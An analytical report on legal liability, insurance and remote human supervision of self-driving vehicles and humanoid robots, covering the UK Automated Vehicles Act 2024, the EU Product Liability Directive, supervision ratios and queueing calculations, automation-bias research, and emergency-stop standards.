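The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without anybody controlling it or monitoring it to intervene immediately. Each authorisation must at all times have an *authorised self-driving entity*, the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. This may be the manufacturer, the developer of the driving system or a partnership of the two, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*. The company must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent to keep the vehicle meeting the requirements for authorisation. A public register records its name.

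When a vehicle such as a robotaxi travels with no responsible person aboard, a *licensed operator* must detect and respond to problems during the journey. The operator must pass the same tests of repute, finances and competence. Anyone who uses a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised system and a licensed operator commits an offence. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets the maximum penalty at two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

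The person in the seat, called the *user-in-charge*, commits no offence if the vehicle runs a red light or otherwise breaks the law by the way it drives while the system is driving. According to the UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a user-in-charge must be awake, sober and licensed but need not watch the road. Once the vehicle demands that the person take over, this immunity lasts only until the time allowed runs out. An international rule on automated lane-keeping allows at least ten seconds, and Britain has yet to set its own figure. The immunity also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, some parking offences, or cases where the person knows that somebody has tampered with the vehicle to make it drive itself where it isn't approved to.

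This immunity applies only to criminal offences, so it does not settle who compensates an injured pedestrian. An earlier law, from 2018, requires insurers to pay the victim, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* notes. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim does not have to work out whether a sensor, the software or the operator failed.

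The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the government or falsify it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if the information would have revealed a risk that then kills or seriously injures somebody. A company may have to nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominee does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. A nominee could easily become a crumple zone too, if the company picks a junior employee and gives them a grand title. The Act reduces this danger by requiring the nominee's consent, and by making senior managers guilty as well if they consent to the offence or connive in it.

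Nobody knows yet how well the scheme works, because much of it has not started. The immunity in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* did not take effect when the Act became law. The UK government can't authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and it was still consulting on a draft in June, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). Ministers want the detailed regulations in place by the second half of 2027, according to the government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

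### Whether these roles fit humanoids

The Act covers vehicles intended or adapted for use on roads, so it does not cover a humanoid in a kitchen. A legislature could still copy its structure for robots like this. The roles of the two companies, the register, the financial checks and the penalties for concealment all transfer well. A register like the British one could also fill a gap in China's robot codes by naming the company that currently answers for each robot.

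The safety standard for self-driving vehicles is hard to apply to humanoid robots. The draft British principles compare a vehicle with a careful and competent human driver. This works because driving is one activity with a test and a rulebook, but housework has neither. One remedy is to approve a humanoid task by task. The Act already requires each authorisation to specify the locations and circumstances in which a feature may drive. A humanoid could similarly get approval to fold laundry anywhere but to carry hot liquids only when nobody else is in the room.

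Teleoperation is a bigger obstacle, because the British scheme is for vehicles that normally drive themselves, whereas most humanoids today are remotely operated, according to Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026). The UK government would allow some remote assistance but wants the driving system to keep final responsibility during it, and would require anyone who drives remotely to hold a driving licence. In a home robot, responsibility would shift at every handover between robot and person, which can work only if the robot records the time of each handover to the second.

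The immunity excludes the person who most needs protection, the supervisor in a distant control room, because a user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. Immunity from driving offences would do little for her even if it applied, since doing household chores carelessly is not an offence. She needs protection from claims for damages, including claims by her employer, for anything the robot did by itself before it asked for help and gave her a reasonable time to respond. The household needs the same protection if the manufacturer has told it that nobody has to watch the robot.

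### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An Arizona parking attendant, then 73, says that a Starship delivery robot crossed in front of her at a university garage in 2023, then reversed into her as she walked behind it. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that the police recorded a cut on her arm and that doctors later found a spinal fracture. Her suit alleges that Starship failed to operate the robot safely. If she has to prove negligence, she must show what a careful company would have done differently, and Starship probably holds most of the data she would need.

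Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. The keeper of a tiger, for example, pays for whatever harm it does. Asaro discusses a suggestion to treat some robots like wild animals and others like domestic ones, but doubts that anyone could tell whether a robot was tame and would stay that way. Manufacturers' strict liability is milder, because the victim still has to prove that the product was defective. In the United States, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits and a safer design was feasible. Legal 500's *Products Liability In Robotics* (2026) warns that neither test fits autonomous systems well; few consumers, for example, have settled expectations of a humanoid.

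A claim that the company failed to warn of a danger is simpler, because the victim doesn't have to show an engineering flaw. The litigator on Mondaq thinks this may be the most readily available claim against makers of home robots, which may not reliably tell a child from an adult.

American juries have awarded large sums over robots since the early 1980s, when one in Michigan awarded $10 million after a robotic system killed a worker in a car factory. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, jurors in Miami set damages at $329 million in August 2025, of which $200 million was meant to punish the company. The jury put one third of the fault on Tesla and two thirds on the driver, who had been reaching for his phone. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta liable for $6 million over the design of its algorithm. None of these cases concerned a household humanoid, but according to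 Legal 500 they show that courts, which used to judge services by negligence, are increasingly willing to apply product liability to software and to robots that companies rent out with monitoring and updates.

The EU has written that change into law. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI. Member states must adopt it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The supplier of a robot's AI model can be liable for a defect in the model alongside the robot's manufacturer, and the manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, so victims can seek logs that the Machinery Regulation makes available only to authorities. A court must presume a defect if one is likely and the case is so technical that the victim would have excessive difficulty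 proving it.

The directive still leaves some victims unprotected. It applies to manufacturers and suppliers, so a fleet operator that trains its supervisors badly is liable only under national law. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and makers of learned models will surely try this defence. The directive also doesn't require any company to carry insurance.

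In China, producers are already liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but it is hard for a victim to prove that a learned model was defective. One proposal for humanoids would make the manufacturer liable, on the ground that it can prevent accidents most cheaply. The liability would not be strict, since the manufacturer would not pay if a reasonable person in the robot's place could not have avoided the accident either, and compliance with official standards could be a full or partial defence. Robots would also carry a black-box recorder, and outside experts would test the software after an accident. Both measures would help victims under any liability rule. The comparison with a person is less convincing, because a robot with a camera in its back could escape liability for hitting somebody behind it whom a person would not have seen. The fairness of the standards defence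 also depends on who writes the standards, and in China the manufacturers take part.

### Companies with little to lose

None of these rules has much effect on a company that can't pay. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million injury, which is an expected harm of $500 a year. A safety device that costs $200 a year and halves the chance prevents $250 of expected harm, so it is worth fitting.

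A wealthy manufacturer will fit the device under strict liability, because it saves $250 in expected damages. It will probably fit it under negligence too, since a court could well find it careless to leave out a $200 device that prevents $250 of harm. A company with only $1 million to lose won't fit it. After a $5 million injury, the company pays $1 million and goes bankrupt, leaving the victim $4 million short. Its own expected loss is therefore only $100 per robot, and the device reduces that by $50, less than the $200 it costs. A large fleet weakens the incentive further, because the company can lose the same million only once. With 10,000 robots, the device would save it only about $24 per robot.

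Compulsory insurance changes the company's decision if the insurer covers the whole injury and charges according to the risk. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, the premium is $500 without the device and $250 with it. Spending $200 on the device now saves the company $250 in premiums, and the victim receives the full $5 million.

| Who bears the loss | Expected yearly cost without the device | With the device | Saving | Worth $200? |
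|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy company, no insurance | $500 | $250 | $250 | Yes |
| Company with $1 million, no insurance | $100 | $50 | $50 | No |
| The same company and an insurer that covers $100,000 | $110 | $55 | $55 | No |
| The same company, fully insured | $500 | $250 | $250 | Yes |

The row with $100,000 of cover reflects the insurance Arizona requires for each delivery robot, according to a lawyer quoted by KYMA. That may be enough for a bruise or a dented car, but it would pay only a small part of the cost of a lifelong spinal injury, and it would hardly change what a company with little money spends on safety. In the example, the insurance and the company's own money must together reach $4 million before the device pays for itself.

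The premium must also fall when the company fits the device. An insurer that charges the same premium for every robot removes even the small incentive the company had to fit it. If insurers can't measure the device's effect, they can still refuse to cover robots without it, or a regulator can require it. Asaro notes that insurance works only if actuaries can assess the risk, and for new robots they have few past claims to work from.

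Shared software also makes robots harder to insure. Insurers can cover thousands of cars cheaply because the cars rarely crash on the same day for the same reason. Legal 500 reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 because a software fault made them disregard road closure signs. A similar fault in a fleet of humanoids could produce hundreds of claims within hours. Insurers would need reinsurance or a state guarantee for such an event, and would have reason to ask how a company releases its updates.

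Existing insurance policies also leave gaps. According to the litigator on Mondaq, manufacturers' product policies were probably not written for a device that keeps changing after sale, and most cyber policies exclude bodily injury. If a hacker makes a robot hit somebody, each insurer could claim that the other should pay. A compulsory policy should therefore cover any injury by the robot, whatever the cause, and let the insurers settle afterwards who pays.

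### The case against strict liability

Critics of strict liability worry that it would keep useful robots off the market. Asaro argues that companies facing large and uncertain liability would adopt the technology slowly or soon go out of business. Only large companies in profitable fields could take the risk. Hobbyists and open-source developers, who have little money to compensate victims, would struggle. If victims can collect full damages from the richest party, manufacturers would also have reason to lock their robots against modification. These effects would strengthen the biggest suppliers, a serious drawback for anyone who wants to prevent a few companies from controlling most robots.

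However, much of the bill exists under any liability rule. In the example, each robot causes $500 of expected harm a year, and under a negligence rule the injured person bears that cost if nobody was careless. A company that can sell its robots only if strangers bear the cost of the injuries they cause may not be producing an economic gain. Full insurance doesn't look prohibitively expensive either, since on these invented figures it would cost about $42 a month, compared with $499 a month for a NEO subscription. Insurance also makes the uncertain bill that worries Asaro predictable. Strict liability also rewards precautions that a court would rarely notice, such as sending the robot through a crowded kitchen less often.

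This reply is weakest for a new company whose robots have no accident record. Insurers may charge it far more than its risk justifies, or refuse to cover it. A shared pool, which every manufacturer pays into until there are enough claims to set separate prices, would keep such companies in the market without leaving victims unpaid. Careful companies would subsidise careless ones for a few years, but that is probably a smaller drawback than uncompensated injuries. The EU directive already protects hobbyists by exempting free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. On balance, strict liability with compulsory insurance is the better rule for robots that work near the public, provided that small companies can buy the insurance.

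### One injury traced through five parties

In a hypothetical accident under the new EU rules, a household owns a humanoid robot whose manufacturer licensed the AI model from another company. The household pays a third company, the operator, for remote help. The robot can't free a pan from a jammed drawer, so it calls a supervisor, who steers the arm, frees the pan and returns control to the robot. Three seconds later, the robot swings round towards the sink and breaks a guest's wrist with the pan. The guest had walked in during the session, and the robot was relying on a picture of the room from before it called for help.

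The supervisor should owe nothing. She was moving the arm moments earlier, but according to the log she followed the procedure, and her camera pointed at the drawer, so she could not have seen the guest. If the robot had hit the guest while she was steering, it would matter whether she had been careful, but her employer would normally pay for her mistake. Asaro explains that this changes when an employee is acting for her own purposes, for instance if she had been using the robot to look through the family's post.

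The operator wrote the procedure she followed. If earlier sessions had ended with robots lurching towards people and the operator had ignored the reports, it was careless and is liable under national law. If this was the first such case, a court would probably not find it careless.

The manufacturer is in a worse position because, to save a few seconds, it left out the fresh room scan that the model supplier's instructions required after every remote session. This omission made the finished robot defective, so the manufacturer has to compensate the guest whether or not anyone finds the company careless.

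The model supplier owes nothing in this case, because its model worked as described. If the robot had scanned the room and the model had failed to detect the guest, the model might have been defective. The guest could then have claimed the full amount from either company, and the two companies would have split it according to their contract.

The household gave an ordinary instruction and did nothing wrong. If it had switched off the robot's obstacle detection, for example, it would share the liability, and its home insurance might cover the guest's injury.

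On the evening of the accident, the guest knows none of this and sees only a brand name on the robot's chest. Each of the five parties has a reason to blame the others. Hill Dickinson recommends that developers, integrators and users allocate responsibility clearly by contract. These contracts determine who finally pays, but they don't bind the guest or help her find the right defendant. For each robot, the law should therefore name one company that pays first, through its insurer, and can then recover the money from the others.

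The manufacturer should answer for a home robot, because it controls the updates and holds most of the data. For a commercial fleet, it should be the operator, which decides where the robots work and who supervises them. If the manufacturer also employs the supervisors, as 1X does with its Experts, a guest harmed by the robot has fewer companies to claim against, and her compensation depends mainly on whether the manufacturer is insured.

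## How many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor can prevent harm only if she has time for a robot that needs help. That depends mostly on the supervision ratio, the number of robots per supervisor on duty. Most of the figures in this section come from robotaxi and self-driving truck companies, because they publish more about remote supervision than makers of other robots do, but the calculations also apply to humanoids and delivery robots.

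### Remote assistance and teleoperation

The American company Aurora allows only remote assistance for its driverless trucks, as Interiano explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). A truck that meets an unusual road closure sends a request to a specialist, who gives it information or advice but can't steer or brake. If nobody answers, the truck is designed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Under teleoperation, where the specialist would drive the truck remotely, its safety would depend on her from moment to moment.

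Teleoperation needs a short connection delay, the time pictures and commands take to travel. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. A robot's hand moving at one metre a second travels 30 centimetres, far enough to knock over a glass or hit a child.

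Remote assistance depends much more on response time, which is the time from the robot's request to the answer, including any wait in a queue. The acceptable response time depends on where the robot is waiting. A robot stopped in an empty warehouse aisle can wait for minutes, but a driverless taxi stopped in a traffic lane may block an ambulance within seconds.

Advice can also be out of date when it arrives, or wrong, so the robot has to check it against what its sensors detect. This is difficult because a robot asks for help when it is unsure, which is also when it is least able to tell good advice from bad. All seven companies that Markey questioned said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

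### What seven companies disclosed

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the seven replies in one file and obtained some of the delay figures in later correspondence.

| Company | Connection delay | Remote driving | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No | 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
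| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms back | No | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | As a last resort, up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Typically 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Only a tool to move a stopped car at 2 mph, never used outside training | Typically 9 hours |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | No | Not given |

Every company refused to say how often its vehicles send requests for help, and none gave a supervision ratio. Waymo called both figures confidential, arguing that they would show competitors how good its engineering was. Nobody can calculate how many supervisors a fleet needs without knowing how often its robots send these requests.

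Markey's office also criticised Waymo for employing half its assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. This is a fair concern if they advise cars about American traffic rules. The office's complaint about the extra 100 milliseconds of delay is weaker, because the whole exchange takes several seconds and the car keeps driving itself throughout. The office concedes that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Markey has asked the federal road safety agency to investigate and is drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

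### From 1 to 3 to 1 to 43

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. This is only a rough estimate of the supervision ratio. Fewer than 3,000 vehicles are in service at once because some are charging or parked. But the 70 assistants include a response team that deals with collisions and the police, which leaves fewer people for ordinary requests.

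The same page makes it possible to put a limit on the number that Waymo withheld. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide over 400,000 rides a week. Each ride can therefore take up at most 1 minute and 46 seconds of human attention on average, even if the assistants never pause. Human Progress quotes a newsletter, The AV Market Strategist, which argues from such figures that robotaxis aren't really remote-controlled cars, and the arithmetic supports that. It doesn't show how often the cars request help, since the same average could come from ten short questions in every ride or one long rescue in every ten rides.

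Chinese regulators started with a much stricter ratio. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) allow fully autonomous taxis to run without staff aboard in designated areas if the city approves and there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. The officers must be able to take control in an emergency. Even this ratio is demanding, because one person can hardly follow three traffic scenes closely enough to take over in any of them.

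The newsletter reports that China has since loosened the requirement, and the companies' figures are consistent with this. WeRide told investors it had 40 vehicles per supervisor in 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026). Its rival Pony.ai had 20. Yet in Saudi Arabia WeRide had only three vehicles per supervisor. Investors like high ratios because they lower the wage bill, so a company has reason to present a rising ratio as technical progress. But a ratio can rise either because the robots need less help or because the company has decided they can wait longer for it.

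### The fan-out formula

Researchers at Brigham Young University in Utah developed a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle, called fan-out:

Fan-out = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time per intervention) + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is the time a robot can work alone divided by the time it then needs help, plus one for the robot she is helping at the moment. If a robot can work alone for 4 hours and then needs 2 minutes of help, fan-out is 240 ÷ 2 + 1, or 121 robots. A supervisor who is steering a robot by teleoperation can look after only that robot, but she can move on to another when the session ends. A home humanoid that works alone for 3 hours and then needs 1 hour of steering gives a fan-out of 4.

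The time per intervention has to include the time the supervisor needs to understand the scene. If she takes a minute to work out where the robot is and what it was trying to do, and then helps for two minutes, fan-out falls from 121 to 81. Companies that time only the help itself will overestimate how many robots each person can supervise.

Both times also change as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, according to its letter to Markey. Better software has cut that category to about 6%. Robots that solve the easy problems themselves should need help less often, but the remaining problems may be harder and take longer to resolve. An operator therefore needs to measure both times again after every major update.

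Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that robots need help one at a time. Real requests arrive at random, so two robots will sometimes need help at the same moment, and one will have to wait.

### How long robots wait

Telephone companies solved this problem a century ago when deciding how many lines to install. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the formulas, which call centres still use.

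The calculation starts with the load, the average number of supervisors who are busy at any moment. Suppose 1,000 robots each need help every 4 hours, and each request takes a supervisor 2 minutes. About 4.2 requests arrive each minute, so on average 8.3 supervisors are busy. With eight supervisors on duty, the backlog of requests would keep growing.

With *a* as the load and *c* as the number of supervisors on duty, the chance that a robot has to wait is:

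Chance of waiting = X ÷ (X + Y)

where X = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a), and Y = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

The average wait over all requests is that chance times the time per intervention, divided by (c − a). The formulas assume that requests are independent, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that any free supervisor can take the next robot in line.

| Supervisors on duty | Robots per supervisor | Requests that wait | Average wait |
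|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 111 | 76% | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| 10 | 100 | 49% | 35 seconds |
| 12 | 83 | 18% | 6 seconds |
| 15 | 67 | 3% | Half a second |

Nine supervisors can do all the work, but the robots wait an average of over two minutes for help, which is longer than the help itself takes. With twelve supervisors, the average wait falls to six seconds.

Some requests can still wait a long time even when the average wait is short. With 12 supervisors on duty, the robots that have to wait spend an average of 33 seconds in the queue, and about 13% of all requests wait for more than 10 seconds. If a robot stopped in a doorway becomes a danger after 10 seconds, an operator that wants to answer 99% of requests before then needs 16 supervisors, or one for every 62 robots. A regulator should set the longest acceptable wait for each kind of place, which would then determine how many robots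 each person can supervise there.

A fixed ratio would also be wrong for small operators. A company with 100 of the same robots and two supervisors has one person for every 50 robots, which is more supervision per robot than one for every 83. But the average wait is 25 seconds, because both supervisors are often busy at once. Large fleets can share supervisors more efficiently, which gives big operators an advantage even if their robots are no better.

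### When every robot asks at once

The formulas fail when requests have a common cause. Suppose a power cut makes each of the 1,000 robots send a request every 20 minutes instead of every 4 hours. At first, 50 requests arrive each minute, but 12 supervisors can clear only six. If robots stop while they wait, half the fleet has stopped after about 17 minutes. The queue eventually stops growing only because waiting robots don't send new requests. By then about 120 robots are still working, nearly 870 are in the queue, and each new request waits almost two and a half hours. The operator would need more than 100 supervisors to keep up with the initial rate of requests.

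Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers, as Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections. Waymo had about 70 people on duty for its entire fleet across all cities. Some cars had also lost their mobile connection, so more supervisors would not have helped them.

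In an emergency, people outside the company also compete for the same staff's time. A city employee who called Waymo that night spent nearly an hour on hold, according to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. A bill that Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced in July 2026 would require a 24-hour hotline between emergency services and robotaxi companies, according to SFist's *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (2026). Unless the hotline had its own staff, it would make the existing queue longer.

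Robots can also block each other. Stanford CIS observes that some of the stranded robotaxis blocked others, so somebody had to free particular cars first. If each request goes to the next free assistant, there may be nobody who can see the whole jam. An operator with many robots in one area therefore needs a supervisor who watches the whole area and can reorder the queue.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would help, but few companies will keep 100 people ready for an emergency when they need only 12 on a normal day. Reducing the load is cheaper. In its reply to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are in real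 time and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. A company can also program its robots to ask fewer questions during a power cut, though they will then make more decisions without a person.

### Fading attention and over-trust

These calculations assume that a supervisor answers correctly whenever she is free, but experiments since the 1940s show that people watching reliable machines often fail to do so.

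Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) investigated why radar operators missed signals. His subjects watched a pointer that moved one step a second around a blank dial and, at long intervals, jumped two steps. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that, although they had no other task.

People also seem to check automation less carefully when its reliability is constant. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught only about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four fifths when it kept changing.

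People also defer to robots that are plainly making mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot took a roundabout route. Then smoke filled the corridor and an alarm went off. All 26 followed the robot to an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in. They may have guessed that the fire wasn't real, but the result is still a reason to doubt that common sense will catch a robot's mistakes.

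Expertise only partly protects people against a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A person who approves or rejects a robot's proposed plan has a similar task and usually less training than a radiologist.

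Skills may also fade if people rarely use them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors began to use AI regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload might explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, a supervisor who has spent six months approving plans may steer badly when she has to take over.

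Waymo's assistants don't watch cars and wait for something to go wrong. This avoids most of the lapses in attention that Mackworth found, but it also means that nobody catches the mistakes a car doesn't notice. Over-trust is still a danger in both kinds of remote supervision, because the assistant usually sees the robot's proposal before she forms her own view. An operator could hide the proposal until she has made her choice, which would add a few seconds to each request.

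The studies also make it easy to dismiss some claims about supervision, such as a company's claim that one person continuously watches 43 robots. Each robot would get about 1.4 seconds of her attention a minute, which is too little to watch it in any meaningful sense, though she may be useful for answering requests.

### When a human in the loop makes things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example in courts or welfare offices. He draws a harsher conclusion from this kind of evidence, arguing that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require. They fail to spot the algorithm's errors, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

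Green argues that the requirement is also harmful because it makes a bad system look acceptable. An agency can answer every criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say. The algorithm stays in use, and that person takes the blame for its mistakes, like the people in Elish's moral crumple zones. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that its form of oversight works. A public body would then decide whether to allow it.

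Green wrote about official decisions, and his argument applies less strongly to robots. A supervisor who guides a robot around a skip sees within seconds whether it got past, while a judge who overrules a risk score may never learn whether she was right. People can clearly help when a robot has noticed a problem and they can see it on a screen.

The objection is much stronger against supervisors who are supposed to catch mistakes that the robot hasn't detected. The attention studies support Green in that case, and a legal duty to appoint a supervisor won't change the result. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to be aware that people trust machines too much, but a warning doesn't enable them to resist that tendency. A regulator should therefore assess a robot as if nobody were watching it, and give the operator credit for a supervisor only if the operator can show which mistakes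 she catches.

### Showing that supervision works

An operator can measure how often supervisors catch mistakes by mixing recordings of known mistakes into the ordinary queue, such as one of a robot proposing to carry a tray through a glass door, and counting how many the supervisors reject. The sample has to be large enough, because a perfect score on 20 planted mistakes is still consistent with a true catch rate of 86%. Supervisors would have to catch 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95%. If supervisors are also meant to notice silent failures, the test must include robots that make a mistake without asking for help.

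Companies already collect some of the data. Waymo says in its letter that it measures whether answers are correct and how long they take, and that it retrains every assistant every six months. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, checked the programme against an industry code in 2025. The audit shows that Waymo follows a recognised procedure, but outsiders can't tell whether the procedure works without the error rate, which Waymo didn't give. Measuring speed could also encourage assistants to approve whatever the robot suggests, because that is the quickest way to clear a request.

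Drills help supervisors keep their skills and prepare for sudden peaks in demand. Supervisors who may have to steer a robot should practise regularly on a simulator, without knowing in advance what will go wrong. The fleet's operator should also rehearse a situation in which all the robots need help at once, with the normal night shift on duty and a realistic number of calls from the fire brigade.

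Workload needs both a minimum and a maximum, because bored people miss signals and overloaded people rush. Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had people manage several missiles in a simulation and found that performance fell once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. The 12 supervisors in the example are already at that limit, since they are busy 69% of the time on a normal day. May Mobility's break after every 75 minutes fits the research on attention well. Aurora's 12-hour shifts are harder to defend, especially at night. However, its specialists answer requests instead of watching continuously, get three or four days off at a stretch, and can report fatigue without penalty.

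A supervisor also needs the authority to stop a robot without asking her manager, and the operator must not count such stops against her. The companies are right to let their vehicles reject advice to move, because the supervisor may be seeing an outdated image. A robot may need to choose a safe place to stop, but letting it reject an order to stop would be dangerous.

An inspector can check most of this in a day by asking for the request log, the longest waits, the results of planted faults and the last ten cases in which a supervisor stopped a robot. If the operator has no such cases, its robots may be very good, or its supervisors may be afraid to stop them, and the planted faults should help to show which. The permit should tie the number of robots in service to the number of supervisors on duty. If three of the 12 supervisors are ill one morning, the average wait for 1,000 robots rises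 from six seconds to over two minutes. Parking about 300 robots brings it back to between six and seven seconds.

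## Stopping a robot safely when something goes wrong

A supervisor with the authority to stop a robot also needs a way to stop it that leaves people safer. Requiring every robot to have an off switch doesn't guarantee this. A two-legged robot may fall over when switched off, a driverless taxi may stop in the fast lane, and a switch that works over the internet is useless when the connection fails.

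A complete requirement for stopping a robot specifies who can stop it, how quickly it must come to rest, what happens if the stop signal never arrives, and who may restart it. It must also specify the safe fallback state, which is what the robot does by itself when it can't go on, such as pulling over or sitting down. In vehicle rules, this is called a minimal risk condition.

### Three categories of stop

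IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the power.

| Category | What the machine does | A bolted-down arm | A standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Brakes lock the joints and the arm stays put | Can fall immediately |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts it | Slows down, then locks | Is safe only if it sits or lies down before the power goes |
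| 2 | Stops and holds its position under power | Holds still, but could move again after a fault | Stays upright while its battery, sensors and software work |

ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops, requires a machine's emergency stop button to cut power either immediately (category 0) or after a controlled stop (category 1). That makes sense for a robot arm, which can't move without power. A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the robot's software, but it may make a humanoid fall. A category 2 stop leaves the power on so that the humanoid can keep its balance, using software that may be the reason somebody pressed the button.

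### Why a humanoid can fall on someone

Prather, Keller and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* for a study group of the engineers' association IEEE. They warn that a humanoid isn't necessarily safe even with the power off and every joint braked, because it may lock in an unstable pose. Current models average 163 cm and 66 kg.

A rigid pole of that size, leaning five degrees, takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at about 25 km/h. The fall releases about 500 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from five metres. A robot whose joints go limp would collapse less violently than the pole, but it could still trap a toddler underneath. A light, soft robot such as NEO would do less damage than most, whatever kind of stop it uses.

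Engineers usually rate a safety function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This works for a relay that either opens or sticks, but Prather and colleagues argue that it doesn't work well for balance, which depends on the floor, the load and whether someone has just bumped into the robot. A robot can fall even when every component works correctly. They would rather measure how often a robot recovers under set conditions. Their tests would push the robot while it stands, load it unevenly, or knock it down and record the force of the impact and the robot's final pose. They concede that nobody can write a test for every combination of task and surroundings, and that nobody has shown that a robot that passes will do as well at work.

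A robot can hurt people while trying to keep its balance. Under many safety standards, a stop must introduce no new hazards, but a robot that steps sideways to stay upright may step on somebody's foot. Prather and colleagues conclude that designers of balancing robots can reduce the danger of a fall but can't eliminate it.

### What Agility and the ISO group propose

The American company Agility Robotics has revised how its robots stop several times. Its third-generation humanoid, Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when it lost contact with the controller, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Agility moved the controller on board, where it can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to rest in a controlled way even if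 the connection drops, and a handheld control for the customer's staff. The company still didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so it kept its robots behind barriers.

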